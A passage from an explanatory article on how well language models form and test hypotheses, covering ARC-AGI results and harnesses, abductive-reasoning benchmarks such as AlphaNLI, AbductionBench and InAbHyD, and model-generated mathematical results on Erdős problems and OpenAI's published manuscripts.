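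When the models received the grids as text, OpenAI's o3 was about as accurate as people or better, but its rules captured the intended concept considerably less often. Many of its rules relied on surface features, such as the arbitrary numbers that stand for the colours. When the models received images, their accuracy fell sharply, but many of their stated rules were right even though they couldn't apply them correctly to the grid. Judging by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate the models' grasp of the concepts in text and underestimate it in images.

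The study tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models from the first half of 2025, so its results don't show how often current models take shortcuts. ConceptARC is also public, and Mitchell's group considers it clear that o3 had trained on some version of ARC. The models also may not have used the rules they stated.

The results are evidence against the view that high scores show humanlike abstraction, but they don't show that the models failed to guess. A rule based on the numbers that encode colours is still a guess. It reflects a different inductive bias from a person's, and it is likely to fail where the puzzle's designer varies something that people would ignore.

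### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win. A model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. In one maze-like game, for example, the player has to discover that there are guards to deal with and moving patrols. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

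Playing these games is closer to scientific inquiry than solving the grid puzzles is. A player has to act to get evidence, form a hypothesis about the rules and the goal, and use it to plan. To make success by luck unlikely, the foundation accepted only levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts. It also tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. The 25 public games are easier than the 110 private ones and share few mechanics with them, so practising on the public games should be of limited use.

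The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

score for a level = (actions a good human player needed / actions the model needed)²

with a cap for exceptionally short solutions. If a person needed 10 actions and a model 20, the model scores 25 per cent for the level. If it needed 100, it would score 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a player who finished only the first one at human speed would score 1/15, or about 7 per cent.

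By that standard, the best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.50 per cent in the paper's April revision. The foundation reports that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average tester's score on the public games at 48 per cent.

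### Why 62.7 and 99.9 per cent answer different questions

By September 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-3 had risen from 0.50 per cent to 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new model achieved this score on the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every developer's models. It also reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different harness.

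The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. On the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI complained in July that its model's private reasoning disappeared after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and that the oldest moves were dropped once the record grew too long. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning and summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning.

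| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. The older model had used the Standard harness, so the gap reflects both a better model and a better memory. Only the Standard scores measure progress between models. They were 0.50 per cent in March, 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in July and 62.7 per cent in September.

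But the higher score is also relevant if the question is whether any machine can work out the rules of these games. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and forming hypotheses doesn't require forgetting them after every move. Memory alone doesn't explain Astra's result. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol similar settings, the model's score on the easier public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, still far below Astra's score on the harder private ones.

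A harness can also smuggle in human knowledge. The foundation found that one harness built by researchers raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game and left it at 0 on another. The researchers had designed it with a few public games in front of them, and its strategy didn't transfer. The Provider Adapter is less open to this objection because it manages memory and contains no strategy for the games. (These figures will date quickly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* already lists newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2.)

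Astra seems to form hypotheses about the games it plays. On the Provider Adapter harness at the maximum setting, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, so it can't have been trying moves at random until something worked. On the Standard harness, it kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, what the controls did and which steps came next. In a separate trial with programming tools, Astra wrote a program to find routes through the maze game, then added rules for combat and later for the moving patrols. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Peirce described inquiry as the same cycle of conjecture and test.

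### New rules or familiar tests?

These scores may have risen either because models have become able to infer unfamiliar rules or because developers have trained them on so many similar tasks that the tests are no longer out of distribution.

The grid puzzles provide evidence for the second reading, since Gemini 3 knew their colour code without being told. Models that did well on these puzzles also scored below 1 per cent when the foundation changed the format to games, as one would expect if their skill had been tied to the old format. But the drop may have had other causes, because the games also required exploration and a long memory, and the harness made remembering harder. By September, the public games had been available for more than five months, long enough for developers to generate imitations and train on them. ARC Prize cannot rule this out because it cannot inspect Astra's training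 data.

However, the strongest form of the second reading doesn't fit ARC-AGI-3, because Astra can't have looked up the rules of a private game unless the game leaked. The foundation considers a leak a small risk for the set it uses to test commercial models. Training on imitations could have taught the model a repertoire of mechanics, such as keys that move things, doors that need a matching shape, and enemies that follow a path. It would still have to discover which of these were present in a new game and how they interacted, which would be a middle guess. Heavy training would mean that the model's range was narrower than its score suggests, but it could still have made guesses within that range.

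A developer could test whether the skill is a trained repertoire or a general ability by training two copies of the same model, one with puzzle games in its training data and one without. Both copies would then play two kinds of new games, some built from common mechanics and some from mechanics absent from all the training games, matched so that people found them equally hard. If the skill is a trained repertoire, the copy trained without puzzle games should do badly on both kinds, and the other should do well only on the games with common mechanics. If the skill is general, both copies should do well on all the games. This experiment would extend the method of the small-model studies to models of commercial size.

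Outsiders can't run it, but they can approximate it by giving an existing model, unchanged, a kind of test first published after its training ended. Sharma and Chopra plan to do something similar with new private problems, the first set due on 1 November 2026, and a rotating pool of rare or newly invented languages. ARC Prize is also working on a successor to ARC-AGI-3. Astra's score on the day that test comes out, before any developer can prepare for it, would be more informative than another point or two on the games Astra has nearly finished.

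## How well language models form and choose explanations

The games and grid puzzles test guessing together with planning and memory. Researchers have also tried to test guessing more directly, by giving a model some observations and asking it for an explanation. Salimi and colleagues surveyed this work and note that it has led to opposite conclusions. One review found that abduction was easier for language models than deduction or induction, while another study found that models often struggled with abduction but did well at deduction. The results conflict partly because some tests require a model to generate a hypothesis and others only require it to select one from a list.

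### Choosing between two explanations

The standard selection test is AlphaNLI, which Bhagavatula and colleagues published in 2020. Each item gives two observations from a short story and two hypotheses about what happened in between. In an invented example, Dana leaves a cake on the kitchen table and returns to find icing on her dog's nose. The two hypotheses are that the dog climbed onto a chair and that Dana put the cake in the freezer. Nobody needs to think of an explanation to answer this, because the freezer obviously doesn't account for the icing.

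The language model that the test's creators trained scored 68.9 per cent and people scored 91.4 per cent, according to *Abductive Computational Systems* (Sood, Grace and colleagues, 2025). Sood and colleagues then tried Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, which scored 86.2 per cent, but they warn that test items may have leaked into its training data.

Choosing at random scores 50 per cent on such a test, so the raw figures overstate how many items a solver can work out. If a solver can work out a share k of the items and chooses at random on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. On that assumption, the early model could work out 38 per cent of the items, Llama 72 per cent and people 83 per cent.

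Newer models have passed the human average. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) combined 27 existing data sets and tested eight language models on them. Gemini-3.8-Flash, a recent Google model, chose correctly on 94 per cent of a sample of 50 AlphaNLI items. The sample is small, and the items have been public for six years.

Jev, a commercial decision system that picks one of the options it receives and produces no text, scored 86.7 per cent on the same items, about as well as Llama did for Sood and colleagues. A system that cannot write down a hypothesis can therefore do well on AlphaNLI. Jev fell far behind Gemini-3.8-Flash on longer cases with many clues, scoring 36.0 per cent against 73.3 on True Detective, a set of mystery stories.

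Models are also more accurate when told that exactly one option is right. When Salimi and colleagues allowed for several correct answers, accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

### Why a free-text hypothesis is hard to score

A selection test has an answer key. When a model has to write its own hypothesis, several answers may be good, and the model can word each in many ways.

A simple solution is to count the words that the model's hypothesis shares with a reference written by a person. If the reference is "The dog ate the cake," the sentence "The dog hated the cake" matches four of its five words, while "Her pet helped itself to dessert" matches none, although only the second explains the icing. Many researchers now use another language model to compare the hypothesis with the reference. This model recognises paraphrases, but it may reject a different but equally good explanation,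 such as a child feeding the dog some cake. Other researchers drop the reference and score hypotheses for qualities such as consistency and simplicity, or ask people to rate them. A program can check whether a hypothesis implies the observations only in formal puzzles.

The evaluation method can change the result greatly. In their survey, Salimi and colleagues had models write hypotheses for the AlphaNLI stories and counted the answers that were valid responses to the task. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from early 2026, reached 94.0 per cent, and a model with only 3 billion parameters reached 64.6. In AbductionBench, a judge model decided whether each hypothesis agreed with the reference, and the average was 38.2 per cent. Differences between the models tested can't explain most of this gap, because even the survey's weakest model scored far above the AbductionBench average.

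In AbductionBench, models averaged 84.5 per cent when choosing between hypotheses about these stories. On e-CARE, a set of questions about everyday causes, they averaged 82.8 per cent for choosing and 47.5 per cent for generating. Salimi and colleagues conclude that proposing an explanation is harder than recognising one. They are probably right, but these numbers exaggerate the difference, because random guessing would score 50 per cent on choosing and the judge may mark down good alternative explanations that a model generates. Salimi and colleagues read samples of the judge's verdicts and adjusted its instructions, but did not systematically measure its reliability.

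### The same diagnosis with and without a list

Medical diagnosis allows a better comparison, because a disease name is easier to match to the right answer than a story is. In the survey, models read a patient's findings and named the most likely diseases, either selecting them from a list of candidates or generating them without one. An answer counted as correct if the right disease was among the top three. The next two tables give the survey's percentages for four of its eleven models, first for selection and then for generation. MuSR is a set of murder mysteries.

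| Selection | AlphaNLI | e-CARE | Diagnosis | True Detective | MuSR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.8 | 78.6 | 70.0 | 21.9 | 54.8 |
| Llama3.1 70B | 83.6 | 87.2 | 93.7 | 29.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 87.4 | 96.7 | 39.7 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 98.7 | 42.9 | 60.8 |
| People, average | 91.4 | 92.0 | not available | 47.0 | 92.1 |

| Generation | Diagnosis | UNcommonsense | ProofWriter | AbductionRules | NeuLR |
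| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama3.1 70B | 51.5 | 37.5 | 7.5 | 88.0 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 33.0 | 14.0 | 95.2 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.0 | 61.5 | 21.5 | 99.6 | 70.8 |

GPT-5.4 put the right disease in its top three 98.7 per cent of the time when it was given a list of diseases, and 63.0 per cent of the time when it wasn't. So in about a third of cases, the model could recognise the right disease on a list but didn't come up with it unaided. The format again explains part of this gap, because a list rules out every disease that isn't on it.

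In UNcommonsense, models explain surprising outcomes, and an automated judge compares each explanation with an improved version of one written by crowd workers. The judge preferred GPT-5.4's explanation 61.5 per cent of the time. This is the closest thing in the survey to a comparison between people and models at generating hypotheses, and it favours the model, though the judge may be biased towards the style of other language models.

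The last three sets avoid this problem. Each gives the model a system of rules and asks for a missing statement, which a strict check accepts or rejects. GPT-5.4's scores still ranged from 21.5 to 99.6 per cent, so no single number can describe how well it generates hypotheses.

Some of the scores were low because the models didn't write out their reasoning. The survey used a short, direct instruction for each task. When Salimi and colleagues asked for a chain of thought in AbductionBench, Qwen-3.5-4B rose from 13.3 to 68.0 per cent on NeuLR, and a small Gemma model rose from 15.3 to 52.7 per cent on ProofWriter. But writing out steps often made open-ended hypotheses worse. On one set of open-ended tasks, GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, fell from 76.7 to 64.7 per cent. A chain of thought seems to help when a model can reach the missing statement by linking premises, but linking premises doesn't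 lead to an idea that they leave open.

### The simplest explanation of an invented world

A model that explains why a dog has icing on its nose may be recalling a similar story. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, reduce this risk by inventing a world for every puzzle. In their data set, InAbHyD, people have ordinary names but belong to categories with made-up names, such as "wumpus". The model reads an incomplete description of the world and some observations, and has to supply the missing facts. These simplified items show the three types of puzzle.

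| Description | Observations | Simplest hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amy, Sally and Polly are wumpuses | Amy, Sally and Polly are cute | All wumpuses are cute |
| All wumpuses are cute, hairy and strong | Amy is cute, hairy and strong | Amy is a wumpus |
| Amy, Sally and Polly are wumpuses | Amy, Sally and Polly are zorpuses | All wumpuses are zorpuses |

Sun and Saparov classify the first type as induction, the second as abduction and the third as a mixture. The second type has the same form as Peirce's inference from white beans to the bag they came from.

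They score each answer in two ways. It is weakly correct if its hypotheses explain all the observations, and strongly correct if they are exactly the missing facts, which are also the simplest explanation. A third measure shows how far an answer falls short of the simplest one:

quality = average use of the model's hypotheses / average use of the missing facts

"Use" is the number of times a hypothesis serves as a premise in explaining the observations, and an answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores 0. In an example with real animals from Sun and Saparov, the missing facts are that Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy and all rodents are mammals, and each is used three times. A model gets the first two right but replaces the third with "all rats are mammals", used twice, and "all squirrels are mammals", used once. It also adds "all cats are hairy", used once. Its five hypotheses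 have an average use of (3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1)/5 = 2, compared with 3 for the missing facts, so its quality is 2/3, or 0.67.

The puzzles get harder as the tree of categories gains levels. With one level and one missing fact, the models were generally above 80 per cent on both measures of correctness. With several missing facts, adding a second level cut accuracy from above 80 per cent to below 50 for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of missing facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. At four levels, the models still explained all the observations in at least 20 per cent of cases, but seldom in the simplest way. GPT-5.4 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, did better than Llama3-70B, but they too found working explanations more often than the simplest ones.

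Distinguishing weak from strong correctness helps separate the two stages of abduction. A weakly correct answer shows that a model can produce hypotheses that work. If the answer isn't also strongly correct, the model either generated a simpler explanation but chose another, or never generated the simpler one, and the score can't distinguish these cases.

Sun and Saparov also examined the models' mistakes. Some models reversed a relation, writing that all mammals are cats, or mentioned things that were not in the puzzle. Others offered an observation as its own explanation, which is like saying that Amy is cute because she is cute. Such an answer doesn't go beyond the observations, so it isn't a middle guess.

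The models' more complicated answers are sometimes reasonable. "All rodents are mammals" makes a claim about mice, which nobody in the example observed, so it is riskier than separate claims about rats and squirrels. The general claim is right here because the researchers built the world from a tree of categories and then hid one of its branches. A model without this information has less reason to prefer the general claim. Sun and Saparov first titled their paper *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor* and later turned the title into a question, which suits the results better.

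Solved examples and training helped a little. When the prompt included eight solved puzzles whose trees had as many levels as the one being tested, the models found the simplest explanation more often at three and four levels. Solved puzzles with a single level made no significant difference. Training Qwen3-4B on similar puzzles raised its strong accuracy by 11.0 percentage points at one level but only 1.5 at four.

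### Noticing a change and identifying it

In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) test whether a model can work out how the rules of a formal system have been changed, rather than which facts are missing from a description, as in InAbHyD. One of the systems in their test, Elenchos, is the lambda calculus, a tiny language that computes only by substituting expressions into functions. The model compares the normal system with a second one that may have been changed. It has to decide whether the rules differ and, if so, which rule would explain the difference in behaviour.

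A calculator shows why the second part is harder. A normal calculator gives 14 for 2 + 3 × 4 because it multiplies first. If another calculator gives 20, something has changed, but it could be adding before it multiplies or working from left to right, since both rules give 20. Entering 4 × 3 + 2 distinguishes them, because the first rule gives 20 and the second gives 14. One odd result is enough to detect a change, but identifying it takes a set of candidate rules and a case on which they disagree.

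Steiglechner and colleagues found that both leading and mid-range models often recognised that a system had changed (Peirce's "surprising fact") but struggled to identify the change (his "hypothesis").

The models did much worse when several changes interacted, and frequently found only some of them. Two changes can hide each other by cancelling out. Suppose a calculator adds one to every sum and subtracts one from every product. It then gives 10 for 2 × 3 + 4, which is correct. A solver who tries 2 + 2 and gets 5 will discover the first change, and may stop looking. Letting the models reason for longer improved their results only modestly, though Steiglechner and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

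### Explanations that the prompt does not contain

A geologist who explains inland fish fossils by an ancient sea has to remember that fish live in water, because the site itself doesn't show this. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether a model can use facts in this way when they appeared only in its training data.

Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three imaginary chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, whatever the language of the question. Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and always picks the wrong one. Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. For each chatbot, they wrote five questions and answers about its name and habits and had these expanded to 300. They checked that none contained an example of the behaviour, so the models could not learn to match a name to a sample of dialogue.

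In the test, the prompt contained a conversation in which the assistant behaved like one of the three chatbots, followed by a question such as "What is your name and how do you behave?" If the assistant had answered English questions in German, the best explanation was that it was Pangolin, but that name did not appear in the conversation. To answer, a model had to match the habit to a description from its training.

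GPT-4o succeeded with Pangolin, giving that name more often after seeing the German replies than before. It failed with the other two, and became less likely to give the name Axolotl after seeing replies full of words that begin with vowels. GPT-4o mini did not reliably give any of the names. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, so in many cases they had picked up the pattern but did not retrieve the fact that would have explained it. Models without the extra training never produced the names.

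The question also asked for the model's own name. Developers train commercial models to give a particular answer to that question, so a model might have linked the replies to Axolotl without saying so. Asking which of several chatbots had written a transcript would have avoided this problem.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained models on replies with a rising share of words that begin with vowels, from about a third to at least 90 per cent. GPT-4o picked up the habit more fully if it had earlier learned the description of Axolotl. The description therefore influenced the model's behaviour, even though the model had been poor at using it to explain what it saw. The model may not have needed to form a hypothesis, since the earlier training could have made such replies more likely.

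### When neither hypothesis explains the observation

Peirce's schema requires that the hypothesis, if true, would make the surprising fact expected. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, tested whether models check this. One of their 216 problems closely follows Peirce's beans:

- Rule: All things that were in the bag are white.
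- Observation: These balls are white.

The model chooses between "These balls were in the bag", "These balls were not in the bag" and "Neither is a good explanation", and the first answer is right. If the rule is instead that all white things were in the bag, it follows that the balls were in the bag, but this doesn't explain why they are white, so the right answer is "neither". "Neither" is the right answer to exactly half of the problems.

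The models did worse at these problems than at deductive versions with the same sentences. Abe and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people look for explanations all the time and seldom reason in syllogisms.

| Model | Solved examples in prompt | Abduction | Deduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | None | 41.7% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 28.7% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | None | 37.0% | 53.2% |
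| Llama-3-70B | 8 | 75.5% | 84.7% |

The overall scores hide a large difference between two kinds of problem. Without solved examples, GPT-4 got 83 per cent of the problems right when one of the hypotheses was a good explanation, but none of the 108 where neither was. A program that always answered "neither" would have scored 50 per cent overall and beaten every model tested without examples. On problems like the one with the altered rule, GPT-4 always chose the statement that followed from the rule. It confused what the premises imply with what would explain them. This is a failure to check a hypothesis, since the model did not have to produce one.

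All four models also did worse when the rule contradicted common belief, as in "All things that are made in the sweet restaurant are spicy". Psychologists call this belief bias in people, who tend to reject a valid argument if they find its content unbelievable. GPT-4 solved 31 of the 66 problems with a believable rule and 23 of the 66 with an unbelievable one. A difference this small could be chance in a single model, but all four models showed a drop. Abe and colleagues think it unfair to blame models for this bias, because models learn from everyday language and are not trained specifically in logic. The bias is useful in everyday guessing, since an explanation that relies on a false rule is usually a bad one. It causes errors here because the solver has to assume that the rule is true.

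Abe and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, all from 2024 or earlier. They limited the models' answers to ten tokens, which left no room to write out any reasoning, so the results can't be extended to current models that reason before they answer.

### Keeping the first hypothesis

AbductionBench includes a test of whether a model revises its explanation when new evidence counts against it. The model has to name the hacking group behind a series of attacks. It receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence in total, spread over four to six instalments, and names a group after each instalment.

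The model named the same group every time in 78.5 per cent of the 400 runs. By Salimi and colleagues' figures, the first answer was wrong in about 326 runs, and the model corrected it by the end in only seven. Gemini-3.8-Flash did best, moving from 40 to 44 per cent.

Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on their first explanation and don't update it. Anchoring may partly explain the results, but the test also depends on whether a model has learned which group uses which methods. A model without that knowledge can't be expected to recognise the group, however much evidence it receives. The researchers also switched off the models' built-in reasoning for these runs, or minimised it where they couldn't switch it off.

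Other tasks in AbductionBench let the model decide what to ask, for example when questioning a simulated patient. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the share of relevant questions and actions fell from 52 per cent at the first step to 25 per cent at the last one measured. The other models showed the same decline. This is partly because easy cases end early, so only the hard ones reach the later steps.

### How good the models' middle guesses are

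A doctor's wrong diagnosis is still a hypothesis, so low scores on these tests show that models often guess badly, not that they can't guess. The easiest InAbHyD puzzles are good evidence that models can make middle guesses. A model that reads about three cute wumpuses and supplies "all wumpuses are cute" has used familiar concepts, such as kinds and properties, to say more than the observations imply. It can't have memorised the facts of this world, because the researchers had only just generated it. Floridi and colleagues could call even this an abductive appearance, but the hypothesis explains the observations and is usually the right one.

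The same evidence doesn't show that models guess as well as people. People have taken AlphaNLI, e-CARE, True Detective and MuSR, which all ask for a choice from a list, but the human scores come from earlier studies and not from the 50-item samples in AbductionBench. For generating hypotheses, the survey compares models with people only on UNcommonsense, where GPT-5.4 beat crowd workers more often than not. Abe and colleagues leave the comparison with people to future work. Sun and Saparov conclude that models fall short of human parsimony, but they compared models with the simplest possible answer, not with people, who might also miss that answer in a tree with four levels.

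The age of the models also matters. On True Detective, the survey's best score was 42.9 per cent, from GPT-5.4, while Gemini-3.8-Flash reached 73.3 per cent in AbductionBench later the same year. The human average is 47 per cent, and the best human solvers exceed 80. Some of the rise between models may come from leaked solutions or from differences in the sample and the prompt. AbductionBench and InAbHyD did not test GPT-6 Astra, which worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and checked its predictions against the screen.

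The models tested have weaknesses in both forming and choosing explanations. They miss diagnoses that they would recognise on a list, and notice that a system has changed without finding the altered rule. They also accept explanations that don't account for the observations, or keep their first answer when more evidence comes in. Someone who uses such a model for suggestions can make up for its poor choices by checking each hypothesis independently. Checking helps less with failures to form explanations, because it can't supply one that the model never proposed.

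## Whether models have made new conjectures in mathematics and science

When a model diagnoses a textbook case or works out the rule of a puzzle, somebody already knows the answer. A result that nobody had before is better evidence of guessing, because the model can't have copied it from its training text. But people usually contribute to such results, so the strength of the evidence depends on who posed the question, who had the idea and who checked it, and on whether the new part was a guess or followed from what people already knew.

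Sometimes the result is not new. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

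### Programs that a model writes and a computer scores

In the card game Set, every card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards make a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. Players can lay out 20 cards without a set among them, but not 21. With eight features there would be 3⁸ = 6,561 cards, and nobody knows how large a collection without a set can be. The record was 496 until FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, found a collection of 512. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe how it works in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*:

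1. The researchers write a program that goes through the cards from highest priority to lowest, keeping each card that doesn't complete a set with two it has already kept. At first, every card has the same priority.
2. The software picks earlier versions of the function that assigns priorities, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes a new version.
4. The program runs the new version and counts the cards it keeps. This is the version's score.
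5. The software stores the new version with its score, discards any that fail to run, and returns to step 2.

People posed the question and wrote the scoring program, so the machine contributed only the priority function. The language model generated the candidates but could not identify the good ones. The rest of the loop selected among them using the scoring program, which could not generate candidates itself. Changing characters at random would have produced new versions that nearly always failed to run, but the model's training on code gave it an inductive bias towards changes that might work.

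A sceptic can fairly reply that the loop needed a vast number of attempts and a perfect way to check them, so we can't infer much about any one guess from its success. It is reasonable to credit the discovery to the whole system. But the process can still count as guessing, since Peirce also left the testing of a hypothesis to a later stage of inquiry. A better reason for caution is that the result is a construction, which shows that 512 cards are possible but doesn't explain anything.

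AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses the same kind of loop to change whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. Both systems depend on a score that measures their progress. Most open questions in mathematics require a proof, and there is no obvious way to score a partial proof.

### Sixty-eight problems from Erdős

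*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on proofs. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 problems then open on his website. A person who settled any of them could have published the solution in a leading journal. The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It works without human help or internet access but can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

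A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, numbers 74 and 126. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. It solved three more, and the total cost was over $220,000. The table simplifies the questions. In it, a network is two-colourable if two colours are enough to give linked points different colours.

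| Problem | Question | Astra's answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | If every selection from n whole numbers has a different sum, must the largest number be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if removing very few links makes any finite part of it two-colourable? | No, if "very few" grows slowly enough | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
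| 126 | Must the number of primes that divide the pairwise sums of n whole numbers grow faster than log n? | Yes, at least as fast as √n | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to 2, is there a two-colourable pattern that networks of n points can avoid until they have about n^α links? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

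On 1 September, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, described breakthroughs of this kind as "real but still fairly uncommon" in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a single OpenAI release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The low score in the first run was therefore partly due to the budget and the choice of model. Even a correct argument could have failed in that run, because writing an argument in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An earlier AI proof of another Erdős problem took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

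### How a proof can need a guess

A model can make guesses while finding a proof, even though the finished proof consists of deductions. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, illustrates this. A tree is a connected network without loops. The conjecture says that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points, as long as n is at least k.

Suppose the points are six people, and a link joins two people who know each other. Under the conjecture, more than six links are enough to guarantee every tree with four points. If the six people form two separate trios, and everyone knows the other two in their trio, there are exactly six links and no tree has four points. Adding a link between the trios creates both trees of that size: a chain of four people, and a person linked to three others.

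In Astra's proof, the n people queue up in every possible order. For each order, the proof counts the acquaintances of the person at the front. If there are m links, the total is

2m × (n − 1)!

because each link has two ends, and each person is at the front of (n − 1)! queues. Astra proved that this total can't exceed

C + (k − 2) × n!

where C is a count of certain copies of the tree, so it is zero if the network doesn't contain the tree. With six people and k = 4, the second term is 2 × 720 = 1,440. Six links give a total of 2 × 6 × 120 = 1,440, which is just allowed with C at zero. Seven links give 1,680, so C must be at least 240 and the tree must be there.

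Queues do not appear in the conjecture. Proving the inequality and drawing the conclusion from it are deductions, but somebody has to think of the inequality first. The inequality fits Peirce's schema fairly well. If it were true, the conjecture would follow as a matter of course, so there is reason to try to prove the inequality. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the right statements of the crucial lemmas (intermediate results) is often much harder than proving them.

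This is a middle guess, since people have been counting arrangements for centuries. It differs from the geologists' sea in that a true lemma already follows from the axioms, so it goes beyond what the mathematician has established but not beyond what the premises imply. The finished proof doesn't show whether Astra thought of the inequality at once or after hundreds of failures.

Solving Problem 1 required a guess about whether a conjecture by Erdős was true. Every selection from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different sum. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best sets people had found, the largest number was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra constructed sets in which the largest number falls below any given fraction of 2ⁿ, provided n is large enough. To find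 them, it had to look for a counterexample to the conjecture.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, sorted into 372 groups. If each group settled one problem, the success rate would be about 9 per cent. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that most of the work used one standard prompt, which told the model to solve the problem even if it was "open". So for most of these results, the model came up with ideas for solving a problem that people had given it.

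A Lean proof lets outsiders be confident that a result is true, provided the formal statement matches the original question. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that about 300 results have such proofs. A company representative said that about half of the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

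The rest are less secure. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript, and it revised 14 more, according to Retraction Watch, a site that tracks corrections in science. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. Tom's Hardware also mentions researchers who found nonsensical explanations and results that others had already obtained. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read the paper on a favourite problem and found it unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin.

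Outside experts have looked most closely at a result on the Riemann Hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) control how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that all the zeros except the negative even integers have a real part of exactly 1/2. The new result, called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had proved any fixed limit below 1 before. According to *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026), the mathematician Alexander Dunn said in October that he believed a second manuscript, with a weaker limit of 11/12, was correct.

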